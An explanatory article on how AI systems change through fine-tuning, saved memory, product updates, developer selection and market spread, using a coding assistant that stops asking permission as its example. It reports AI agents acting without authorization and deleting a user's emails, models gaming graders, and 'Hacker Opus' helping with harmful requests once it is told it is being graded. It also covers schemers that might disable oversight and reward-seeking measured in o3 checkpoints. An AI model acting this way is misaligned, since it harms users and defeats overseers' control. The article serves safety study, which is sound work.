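# Fine-Tuning, Deployment Updates and Population-Level Selection: Telling Apart the Ways AI Systems Change

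## What "training", "learning" and "self-improvement" can refer to

AI systems change in several ways, both before and after release. A developer can adjust the numbers inside a model. An agent, which is a model with tools that let it act, can write notes and read them the next day. A company can replace the model behind a product, or customers can gradually switch from one model to another until the first disappears. Writers on AI risk use "training", "learning", "evolution" and "self-improvement" for all of these processes. But the processes differ in what changes, what selects the changes, what carries over to later versions and how fast they happen, so a conclusion about one may not hold for another.

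Suppose a software company's coding assistant asks an engineer for permission before it deletes files or touches the live database. One month, it starts acting without asking. The company could complain to the vendor, delete the assistant's saved notes, or switch vendors. Which of these would help depends on where the new habit came from.

### Weights, context, copies and descent

The assistant is built around a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes. The context is everything the model receives as input when it is used: the vendor's standing instructions, the engineer's request, the files the assistant has opened, and any saved notes that the surrounding software adds. Changing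 the context can completely change the response without changing any of the weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. A company can start thousands of running copies from one checkpoint without repeating the training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that deployments that share a model may also share its vulnerabilities. Two copies of the same checkpoint can still treat the same request differently because only one of them has a particular note in its context.

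A lineage is a series of models or agents in which each derives from earlier ones. A model can derive from another through its weights, when a developer starts from an existing checkpoint, or through data, as when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. Agents can also derive from one another through code. In the experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), a lineage is a sequence of programs that a language model repeatedly edits, while the language model itself stays the same.

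Developers usually build an AI system in a fixed order of stages, though the stages overlap in practice. They first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune this base model, either on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate between fine-tuning and evaluation until the test results satisfy them. They then combine the model with other software, release the resulting system, and monitor and update it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing.

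### Five origins for one habit

The habit could come from fine-tuning. Suppose the vendor rewarded the model for finished tasks. Pausing for permission sometimes leaves a task unfinished, so the training would have shifted the weights towards not pausing. Every copy of the new checkpoint would then have the habit, at every customer, even with no saved notes.

It could also come from a stored memory, with the weights untouched. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested this with two models and no attacker. The first model condensed an organisation's history of permissions and revocations into a memory, and the second acted on requests using only that memory. In the worst condition, where the first model updated structured records piece by piece, the memory showed permission that nobody had given for up to 45.4% of the unauthorized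 requests. Once such a record existed, the second model carried out the forbidden action in 99.0% of trials. Replacing the faulty memory with a correct one, while keeping the model and request the same, nearly eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions, which is good evidence that the fault lay in the memory. The fault was not inevitable, since unauthorized actions fell to about 1% when the first model read the whole history at once.

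A stronger model would not necessarily help. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and the code didn't show which. Agents in a later session repeated the mistake of using the unapproved module every time without a saved note, and never with one. The results were the same for a leading model and a weaker one.

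Losing an instruction can change an agent's behavior as much as gaining a false one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent access to her email and told it to ask before acting. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that in the real one the agent lost the instruction and deleted her messages. Accounts differ on how many it deleted. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the instruction disappeared during context compaction, the step in which software shortens a long context to make room. This explanation doesn't require a change in the model's weights.

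The change may also come from a product update. The vendor may have edited the standing instructions to cut down on interruptions, or connected the product to another model. In the second case, the product keeps its name but every weight may be different. Customers would say that the assistant had picked up a bad habit, although they would be using a different model.

Or the vendor may have had two finished candidates, one that asked for permission and one that didn't, and released the second because it completed more tasks in a test that ignored permissions. This choice determined which candidate customers would use, but didn't change how either one behaved. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that an evaluator that rewards task completion but overlooks permission violations may keep favouring unsafe updates.

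Finally, the change may be in the market. A model family that skips the question feels faster, so customers switch to it and other vendors build on it. The average assistant in the industry then asks less often, though no individual model has changed. The habit can also spread under other brand names. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, has relied on downloadable weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A habit in the original weights could carry over into such a product unless further training removed it.

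A change with one origin can also lead to a change with another. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that come across the same workaround for a permission check. One gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again. A model trained on records of that work may then learn the shortcut, so that it is stored in the model's weights as well as in the saved skill.

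Their notation keeps the parts separate. The state of a system at step $t$ is

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the computing substrate, $\theta_t$ the weights, and $A_t$ everything else that persists: the agent's memory, written $M_t$, together with its skills, tools and workflows. A round of improvement then has three steps. An updater generates a set of candidate changes from experience, an evaluator guides the selection of one of them, $\Delta_t^{\star}$, and the system commits it, which gives $S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$. Nothing in the formula assumes that the change is an improvement. A false permission in $M_t$ and a trained tendency in $\theta_t$ can produce the same skipped question, but they need different repairs. A shift in market share alters no term for any single system. It alters how many systems are in each state.

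The table applies the same separation to the assistant's five possible histories. The timescales are rough.

| Question | Fine-tuning | Stored memory | Product update | Developer's choice among candidates | Spread through the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The weights | Notes, skills and other saved context | Instructions, tools, permissions, or the model itself | Which candidate goes forward | Each model's share of use and of derived products |
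| Where do variants come from? | Adjustments that the training algorithm computes | The agent's experience and what users tell it | The vendor's engineers | Different training runs, data and checkpoints | Rival developers, and people who modify open weights |
| What chooses among them? | The algorithm, guided by examples or rewards | The agent, or software that saves and retrieves notes | The vendor | The developer, using tests and judgement | Buyers, users and other developers |
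| What passes to later versions? | Weights | Saved text or code, if the next version reads it | The new configuration | The chosen checkpoint, habits included | Weights, data and code from popular models |
| How long does it last? | Until further training or a new checkpoint | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry | Until the next update | As long as the developer builds on the choice | Until users and builders move elsewhere |
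| Who can reverse it? | Whoever holds an earlier checkpoint | The user or operator, if they find the entry | The vendor | The developer, if the rejected candidates survive | No single party |
| Typical timescale | Hours to weeks | Seconds to days | Minutes to months | Days to months | Months to years |

Reversal is harder in practice than the memory column suggests. Programmers can use version control to return a codebase to yesterday's version with one command, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, observes that the memory layer of coding agents does not use it. An engineer could therefore undo the damage to the code but leave in place the note that caused it. The speed of a change also does not identify the process behind it. Cursor has reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint of its code-completion model and gather the data for the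 next training step, so a change of behaviour between morning and afternoon could come from new weights as easily as from new notes.

### What a thermostat does not do

"Adaptation" is as loose a word as "learning". Sienicki and Sienicki use the example of a thermostat, which responds to every change of temperature even though the rule linking temperature to heating may never change. Responsiveness is therefore not enough to show learning. A language model can likewise answer differently as its instructions, examples and observations vary while its weights stay the same. If the coding assistant asks for permission on Monday and not on Tuesday, it may be applying the same weights to two different contexts.

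The thermostat example separates response from lasting change, but it doesn't cover systems that keep notes, and writers disagree about those. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that a surrounding system may store what the model's weights do not. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent "adaptive" if it updates reusable state from experience, and "self-evolving" if the updates happen inside its own running loop. A note-taking assistant with frozen weights can meet both definitions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) excludes changes of behaviour within an episode and counts only changes in the learning system itself, such as its architecture or its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), so the same assistant would probably not qualify.

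Other terms are ambiguous in the same ways. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* treats the repeated editing of a program as recursive self-improvement even though the model doing the editing never changes, whereas Gong and colleagues reserve "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evolution, using "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants and "Lamarckian" for the inheritance of learned improvements. In the assistant's case, releasing the candidate that skips the check would be Darwinian, and training the next model on that candidate's work would be Lamarckian.

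### Training and deployment as bundles of properties

The most common distinction is between training and deployment. In an August 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, Erik Jenner argued that each term combines several properties that need not occur together. In the usual picture of training, the developer modifies the weights, and mistakes do little harm because the model runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or because nobody relies on its output. In the usual picture of deployment, the weights often stay fixed, mistakes can do serious harm, and the inputs may differ from those in training and drift in unforeseen ways.

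Jenner gives exceptions to each. A company can keep fine-tuning a model that customers already use. A robot that learns by trial and error can wreck expensive hardware during training. OpenAI did not sandbox WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, while training it. Inputs can also shift during training, as a model becomes competent enough to reach situations that earlier versions never did. Jenner concludes that the properties don't always occur together and that each is a matter of degree. He advises anyone arguing from "training" or "deployment" to work out which property their argument depends on and to state the claim in terms of that property. In 2022 he thought the two-phase picture was still usually a good approximation, but he expected exceptions to become more common.

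A reader replied that the scheme leaves out testing, in which the weights stay fixed, failures do no harm, and testers deliberately choose inputs unlike the training data. The reader also wanted developers to keep the phases sharply separate. Jenner largely agreed that this would be valuable, but doubted that a sandbox could contain a very powerful system and suspected that training on the live web was too useful for companies to give up. The reader's point about testing supports Jenner's, because testing combines the fixed weights usually associated with deployment and the harmless failures usually associated with training.

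The exceptions have since become commercial practice. Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, from live use and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. It prefers real users to simulated ones because simulating users introduces modelling error. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company collects interactions, turns them into rewards (based, for instance, on whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message), updates the weights, tests the candidate and releases it. The weights therefore change during deployment, and people at work encounter the mistakes of a model still in training. Each cycle also combines fine-tuning, a developer's decision about a candidate and a product update. If an assistant began to skip permission checks under this system, "it learned this in deployment" would be true but would not identify the fault, which might lie in rewards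 that favoured skipping or in tests that failed to catch it.

Jenner's advice bears on the common reassurance that an assistant is safe to use because it passed its tests before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains one way this can fail: safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning updates, so continued learning might gradually overwrite it. Freezing the weights after the test would prevent this, but would do nothing about a false permission in a notes file. The reassurance holds only if nothing that shapes the assistant's behaviour has changed since the test, including saved context, and if the test resembled the real use. Yue had tried her agent for weeks on a test inbox, but the instruction to ask first dropped out of its context when she used it on her real one.

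## Fine-tuning: how one model's weights change

A language model starts as a base model, which predicts how a text will continue. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of "The cat sat on the", which a base model might continue with "mat". A base model can imitate almost any author, careful or reckless. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights until it plays one character nearly all the time, usually a mild-mannered assistant. Fine-tuning can use examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning.

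### One update from an example

Suppose an engineer asks the coding assistant to clear out some old files, and the model can reply in three ways: ask for permission (probability 0.5), delete at once (0.4) or refuse (0.1). A real model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the arithmetic at each token is the same.

A training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ for the model to copy. Say that in this example the assistant deletes at once. The training algorithm runs the prompt through the network, reads off the probability of the desired reply, and computes a loss, which is large when that probability is small:

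$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

It then works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose for simplicity that the model stores a separate score for each reply and turns the scores into probabilities. The update then adds $\eta(1-p)$ to the score of the desired reply and subtracts $\eta p$ from the score of every other reply, where $p$ is that reply's current probability. With $\eta = 1$, which is far larger than developers use, the desired reply, deleting at once, rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and asking falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Asking lost probability because the example showed a different reply, not because anyone marked asking as a mistake.

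### One update from a reward

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and a grader (a program or another model) scores them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write out the steps for GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the assistant tries the file task four times. It asks for permission three times and deletes at once on the fourth. The grader gives 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, so only the deletion scores. The algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt beat its group:

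$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The deletion gets an advantage of 1.73 and each request for permission gets −0.58. With separate scores again, the score of a reply $c$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell(c) = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\left[\mathbb{1}\{a_i = c\} - p(c)\right]$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $a_i$ is the reply on attempt $i$, and the indicator is 1 when that reply is $c$ and 0 otherwise. If deleting at once began at 0.25 and asking at 0.75, one update with $\eta = 1$ takes deletion to 0.44. Had all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and nothing would have changed.

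Another difference is that supervised learning works from a fixed set of data, whereas in reinforcement learning each update changes the data that the next one will use (*Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An assistant that deletes more often produces more deletions for the grader to reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses a simple simulation to study how a model's starting probabilities affect the rest of training. A reply that the model never produces gets no reward, however good it would have been.

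*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how much this matters, using models that could stick with a rule or switch to an alternative called the hammer. When switches made up 1 in 23 decisions in the models' original training text, the models learned when to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit of sticking with the rule and leave the model performing worse than before. In one run, however, the model's probability of switching on one of the rules rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the hammer on that rule during training.

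### Why a narrow change spreads

With separate scores for every prompt, that could not have happened. Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation of exactly that kind, in which prompts outside the current batch kept their old scores. In a neural network, one set of weights computes the scores for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt can move the others. For a small update that reinforces reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the effect on a different reply $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$ is roughly

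$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The product on the right is positive when the same weight changes would make both replies more likely. If deleting files without asking and sending emails without asking rely on overlapping weights, rewarding one also makes the other more likely, even if the training data contains no emails.

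The changes to the weights can be quite simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of eight models and seven algorithms, found that one dominant direction in the weight update accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites analyses in which reinforcement learning altered only a small subset of the weights. Even a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, since many behaviours may depend on the weights that changed.

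The best-known case of unwanted spread is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write code with vulnerabilities and backdoors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then told a bored user to try taking expired medications, recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. None of this was in the training examples. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

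In a variation on the experiment, the user in the training examples wanted insecure code for a cybersecurity class, and the model learned to write it without turning malicious elsewhere. So insecure code alone does not cause the spread. What the examples imply about the writer also seems to matter, which makes sense for a network that first learned to predict text by inferring who wrote it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly proposes that reinforcement learning may reinforce the high-level features that produced an output along with the output itself.

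In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training a model to cheat its grader could also cause emergent misalignment. But in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and the damage was more contained. According to Astral Codex Ten, this model, called "Hacker Opus", readily cheated on benchmarks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would do such things once the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This failure is narrower than the one Betley and colleagues found, but it is still worrying because anyone who can make a request look like a graded task may be able to trigger it.

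Explanations differ on which learned behaviors carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over, while multi-step plans do not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts more weight on the type of grader. In his account, models can hack an automatic test but can only flatter or manipulate a grader that applies loose criteria, and they may treat people like the second kind of grader. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

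Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an OpenAI study in which researchers mixed a small share of realistic conversations into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading).

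### Why researchers call it selection

An update makes outputs that scored well more common and others rarer, much as a breeder makes a chosen feature more common in a herd. An idealised rule expresses this for a set of behaviours with probabilities $p_i$ and rewards $r_i$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta r_j}}$$

The number $\eta$ is now the strength of selection. The rule follows from the common training objective of maximising the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) uses the rule in this form, with $\eta$ equal to one divided by the strength of the penalty.

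Suppose the coding assistant takes a shortcut, skipping the permission check, with probability 0.10, and does honest work otherwise. The shortcut earns a reward of 1.0. Honest work earns 0.8 because the grader marks it down for pausing. With $\eta = 1$, each update multiplies the odds of the shortcut by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The odds start at 1 to 9, so they become even after $\ln 9 / 0.2 \approx 11$ updates. The shortcut's probability is 23% after 5 updates, 86% after 20 and 98% after 30. Honest work almost disappears despite its high reward, because only the difference in reward matters. If the shortcut started at a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead, it would still pass even odds after only 35 updates.

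Real training can change behaviour more slowly or more quickly than this rule. The rule adjusts every behaviour at every step, whereas GRPO can only compare attempts that the model makes. When the shortcut has a probability of 0.10, a group of eight attempts contains no shortcut 43% of the time, and if every honest attempt scores 0.8, the model learns nothing from that group. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, over 99% of groups contain no shortcut. But GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. When a group contains only two different scores, a gap of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a gap of 2, so a slight advantage would be enough to make the shortcut more common.

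The same equation describes competing populations. Let $p_i$ be the market share of an AI product and $r_i$ its growth rate. If a product starts with a tenth of the market and grows by a factor of $e^{1.0}$ each month, while its rivals grow by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, it will also overtake them in 11 months. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models one such population, a lineage in which many copies of an agent inherit a way of trading one objective against another.

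In the coding assistant, though, the shares are probabilities inside one network. The same weights can produce either the shortcut or honest work from the same prompt, depending on a random draw. A customer can drop one product and keep another, but the shortcut has no separate copies to delete. It has no separate line of inheritance either, because each update changes the weights that both behaviours rely on. An update may therefore change how the assistant does honest work as well as how often. So the equation alone doesn't support conclusions that depend on variants surviving or reproducing separately.

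### Traits that nobody rewarded

The comparison with breeding also helps to explain side effects. Soubki and colleagues show that changes during training obey the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. If $s$ measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and $\omega$ is the output's new probability divided by its old one, the average trait level $T$ changes by

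$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance is positive when outputs that gain probability tend to show the trait. The remaining term measures changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for any trait visible in the output, since a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. In the example above, the first update raises the shortcut's probability from 10% to 11.9%, and the covariance accounts for the entire increase.

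A trait can covary with reward and spread even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself, because it tends to occur alongside something the grader does reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the Soviet experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

To test this, they trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions. Prompts included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They ran 100 updates for each of several versions, which differed in how often the suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Training had reinforced deference because it led to more correct answers, and the models kept deferring in the test even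 though it led to wrong ones. When the suggestion was right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, changing it had almost no effect by the end of training. A suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess among four options.

The final changes the equation implied were within 0.033 of the measured changes. In another experiment, the researchers followed 15 internal features of a larger model and found a correlation of 0.98 between estimated and measured changes. These fits are impressive, but the equation attributes a change between two checkpoints after the fact. Soubki and colleagues do not present it as a way to forecast the rest of a training run.

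### The behavioral selection model

Counting a model's outputs doesn't reveal what produced them, which matters when the model meets a situation its training didn't cover. The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, applies the idea of selection to the computations behind the outputs. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. For example, a pattern might make a robot more likely to reach for litter when litter is in view. A pattern's influence is how much removing it would change the probabilities of the AI's actions, and across how many situations. Selection favours a pattern when training increases its influence.

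Some patterns in this model are motivations. A motivation for X favours actions that it predicts will lead to X. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything like a human desire.

They estimate how strongly training favours each pattern with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. For a coding agent, arrows run from the agent's actions to the tests it passes and the score it gets from a reward model. These determine its reward, which in turn determines how much influence the pattern behind the actions will have once the agent is in use. Suppose a pattern makes the agent seek a high reward figure in the log files. If the agent edits the log without affecting the reward that training uses, the pattern gains no influence. If the agent's best option is to pass more tests, both the logged figure and the real reward go up, and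 the pattern gains influence.

Three kinds of motivation come out as maximally fit in this simplified picture:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim for influence itself or for something that closely causes it. A reward-seeker, which aims for reward, is the standard example.
- **Schemers** aim for something that influence would later make possible, such as long-term power, and pursue reward as a means to it.
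- **Optimal kludges** are patchworks of narrower drives, such as passing a particular type of test or pleasing a particular reward model, that together earn the maximum reward.

A reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all skip the permission check during training if that earned the most reward. After deployment, they could behave very differently. A reward-seeker might keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn reward, while a schemer might try to disable oversight once it had a real chance. A kludge's behavior would depend on its parts. Developers intend the model to be motivated to follow instructions, but that motivation is less fit than any of these three whenever breaking an instruction earns more reward.

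High fitness still doesn't make a motivation likely. The model combines selection with an "implicit prior", which covers everything else that makes some patterns easier to reach. Current models probably finish training without learning many cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. The prior may favour schemers, since very many long-term goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. One commenter objected that counting goals means little without an account of which patterns neural networks tend to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed there. The behaviour then no longer conflicts with instructions, so an obedient model can earn nearly as much reward as a reward-seeker.

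Mallen and Shlegeris list other limits. The basic graph leaves out developers who test models and discard some of them, and ideas that spread through shared memory. It assumes that the AI understands the consequences of its actions fairly well. It also handles path dependence poorly. For example, a model penalised for a crude cheat early on may never try the subtle version that would have been rewarded. If the model is updated during use, one must also ask which patterns have influence at a particular time. In a later clarification, Mallen said that the original account should have given more weight to reflection, in which an AI reasons about its own aims, and that this might be the main source of its motivations. In the same post, Mallen warned against treating reward hacking as proof of reward-seeking, since a kludge or a schemer could cheat in the same way.

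### Measuring reward-seeking

Watching an obedient model and a reward-seeker in training won't separate them if they do the same thing whenever the grader rewards obedience. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of false documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. A model that serves users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

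The conflict between the two was essential because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, the models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing. The researchers then tested the revised method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

They applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage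 points during reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with the grader on style, though the strength of the trend varied. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so later checkpoints were probably not just more responsive to the documents in general.

In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to hack its rewards shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Together these results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. They are weaker evidence about the assistants people use, because companies add safety training and Højmark and colleagues mostly tested programming tasks, where graders are unusually prominent.

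The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find it when repeating the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The training runs of o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't show what made o3 more sensitive to its grader.

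One candidate is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over skills that earn reward in a single environment. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 updates. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets about 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but only about one if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in every environment, and so be strengthened by every update. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. But as a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so varied training could strengthen ordinary competence in the same way.

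*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this line of work into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait.

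## Adaptation while the weights stay fixed

An agent's behaviour can also change without any training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output of an agent with a memory as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the task, $M(x)$ is whatever the software retrieves from memory for that task, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Fixed-weight adaptation changes $M(x)$, or the instructions and tools that come with it, and leaves $\theta$ alone.

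### Examples, notes, skills and instructions

If an engineer gives a coding assistant three transcripts in which it asked before deleting files, the assistant will probably ask the next time too. Researchers call this in-context learning. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) discusses the hypothesis that pretrained networks can carry out a kind of learning algorithm while they process their input. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context, and it doesn't carry over to other conversations.

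A memory store keeps notes outside the model, in files or a database. A note can last for years and affect any agent that reads the store, including one built on a different model. Deleting the note may not remove its influence, because an agent may already have used it to write a summary or a general rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair these summaries and rules, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

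A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file, that an agent can follow in later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves this procedure as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a new machine, and the agent installs the same script. Anyone who copies the skill library also gets the skill, so removing it means finding every copy.

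Edits to a product's instructions or tools reach all its users at once and last until the operator reverses them. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI blamed one employee's unapproved change to the prompt. Restoring the old text usually undoes such an edit. Removing a tool stops an agent from using it again but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done with it.

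### During a task or between tasks

Gao and colleagues classify adaptation by when it happens. In machine learning, "test time" means when a model is in use. Intra-test-time adaptation happens during a task and aims to solve that task, as when an agent revises its plan after an unexpected error. Inter-test-time adaptation happens between tasks and aims to improve performance on later ones, as when an agent writes down a lesson after finishing a task.

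Adaptation during a task and adaptation between tasks can each use context or change the weights. Between tasks, some agents save a workflow as text, while others fine-tune on their own past attempts. During a task, one method in the survey creates a practice example for a difficult input, makes a small temporary update to the weights, and resets them afterwards. Another, LADDER, generates easier or related versions of a hard problem and runs reinforcement learning on them before trying the original again.

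An engineer who hears that a system "learned between tasks" still doesn't know whether to look for the change in its notes or its weights. A survey of agent reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sorts methods by that difference instead.

### EvoTest, step by step

In *EvoTest*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm that learns between attempts without changing any weights. They tested it on text adventure games such as *Zork*, in which a player types commands and earns points. The agent replays each game from the same starting position, trying to score higher each time.

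Everything it learns goes into a configuration $\chi = (p, M, h, u)$. Here $p$ is the prompt, $M$ the memory, $h$ a group of settings such as how random the model's choices are, and $u$ the routines that consult the memory and summarise progress. Each round has four steps:

1. A model called the Actor plays a whole game with one configuration.
2. A second model, the Evolver, reads the transcript. The memory gains a record of which moves earned points and which led nowhere.
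3. The Evolver proposes several new configurations. One might add a rule against walking in circles, and another might make the Actor's choices more random.
4. The algorithm picks either the old configuration or a new one for the next game.

The choice in the last step uses a formula from the study of gambling machines, the upper confidence bound:

$$\text{score}(\chi) = \hat\mu(\chi) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1 + n(\chi)}}$$

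where $\hat\mu$ is the configuration's average result so far, $n$ is how often the Actor has used it, $N$ is the number of games played, and $\beta$ controls how much the algorithm favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3. After eight games, an old configuration has averaged 60% of the maximum points over five games, and a new one earned 50% in its only game. The new one scores 0.81 and the old one 0.78, so the new one gets another try. If it then earns only 30%, its score falls to 0.66 and the algorithm goes back to the old one. When He and colleagues replaced this rule with one that simply took the best result so far, the agent sometimes committed itself to a configuration that had been lucky once, and its scores collapsed.

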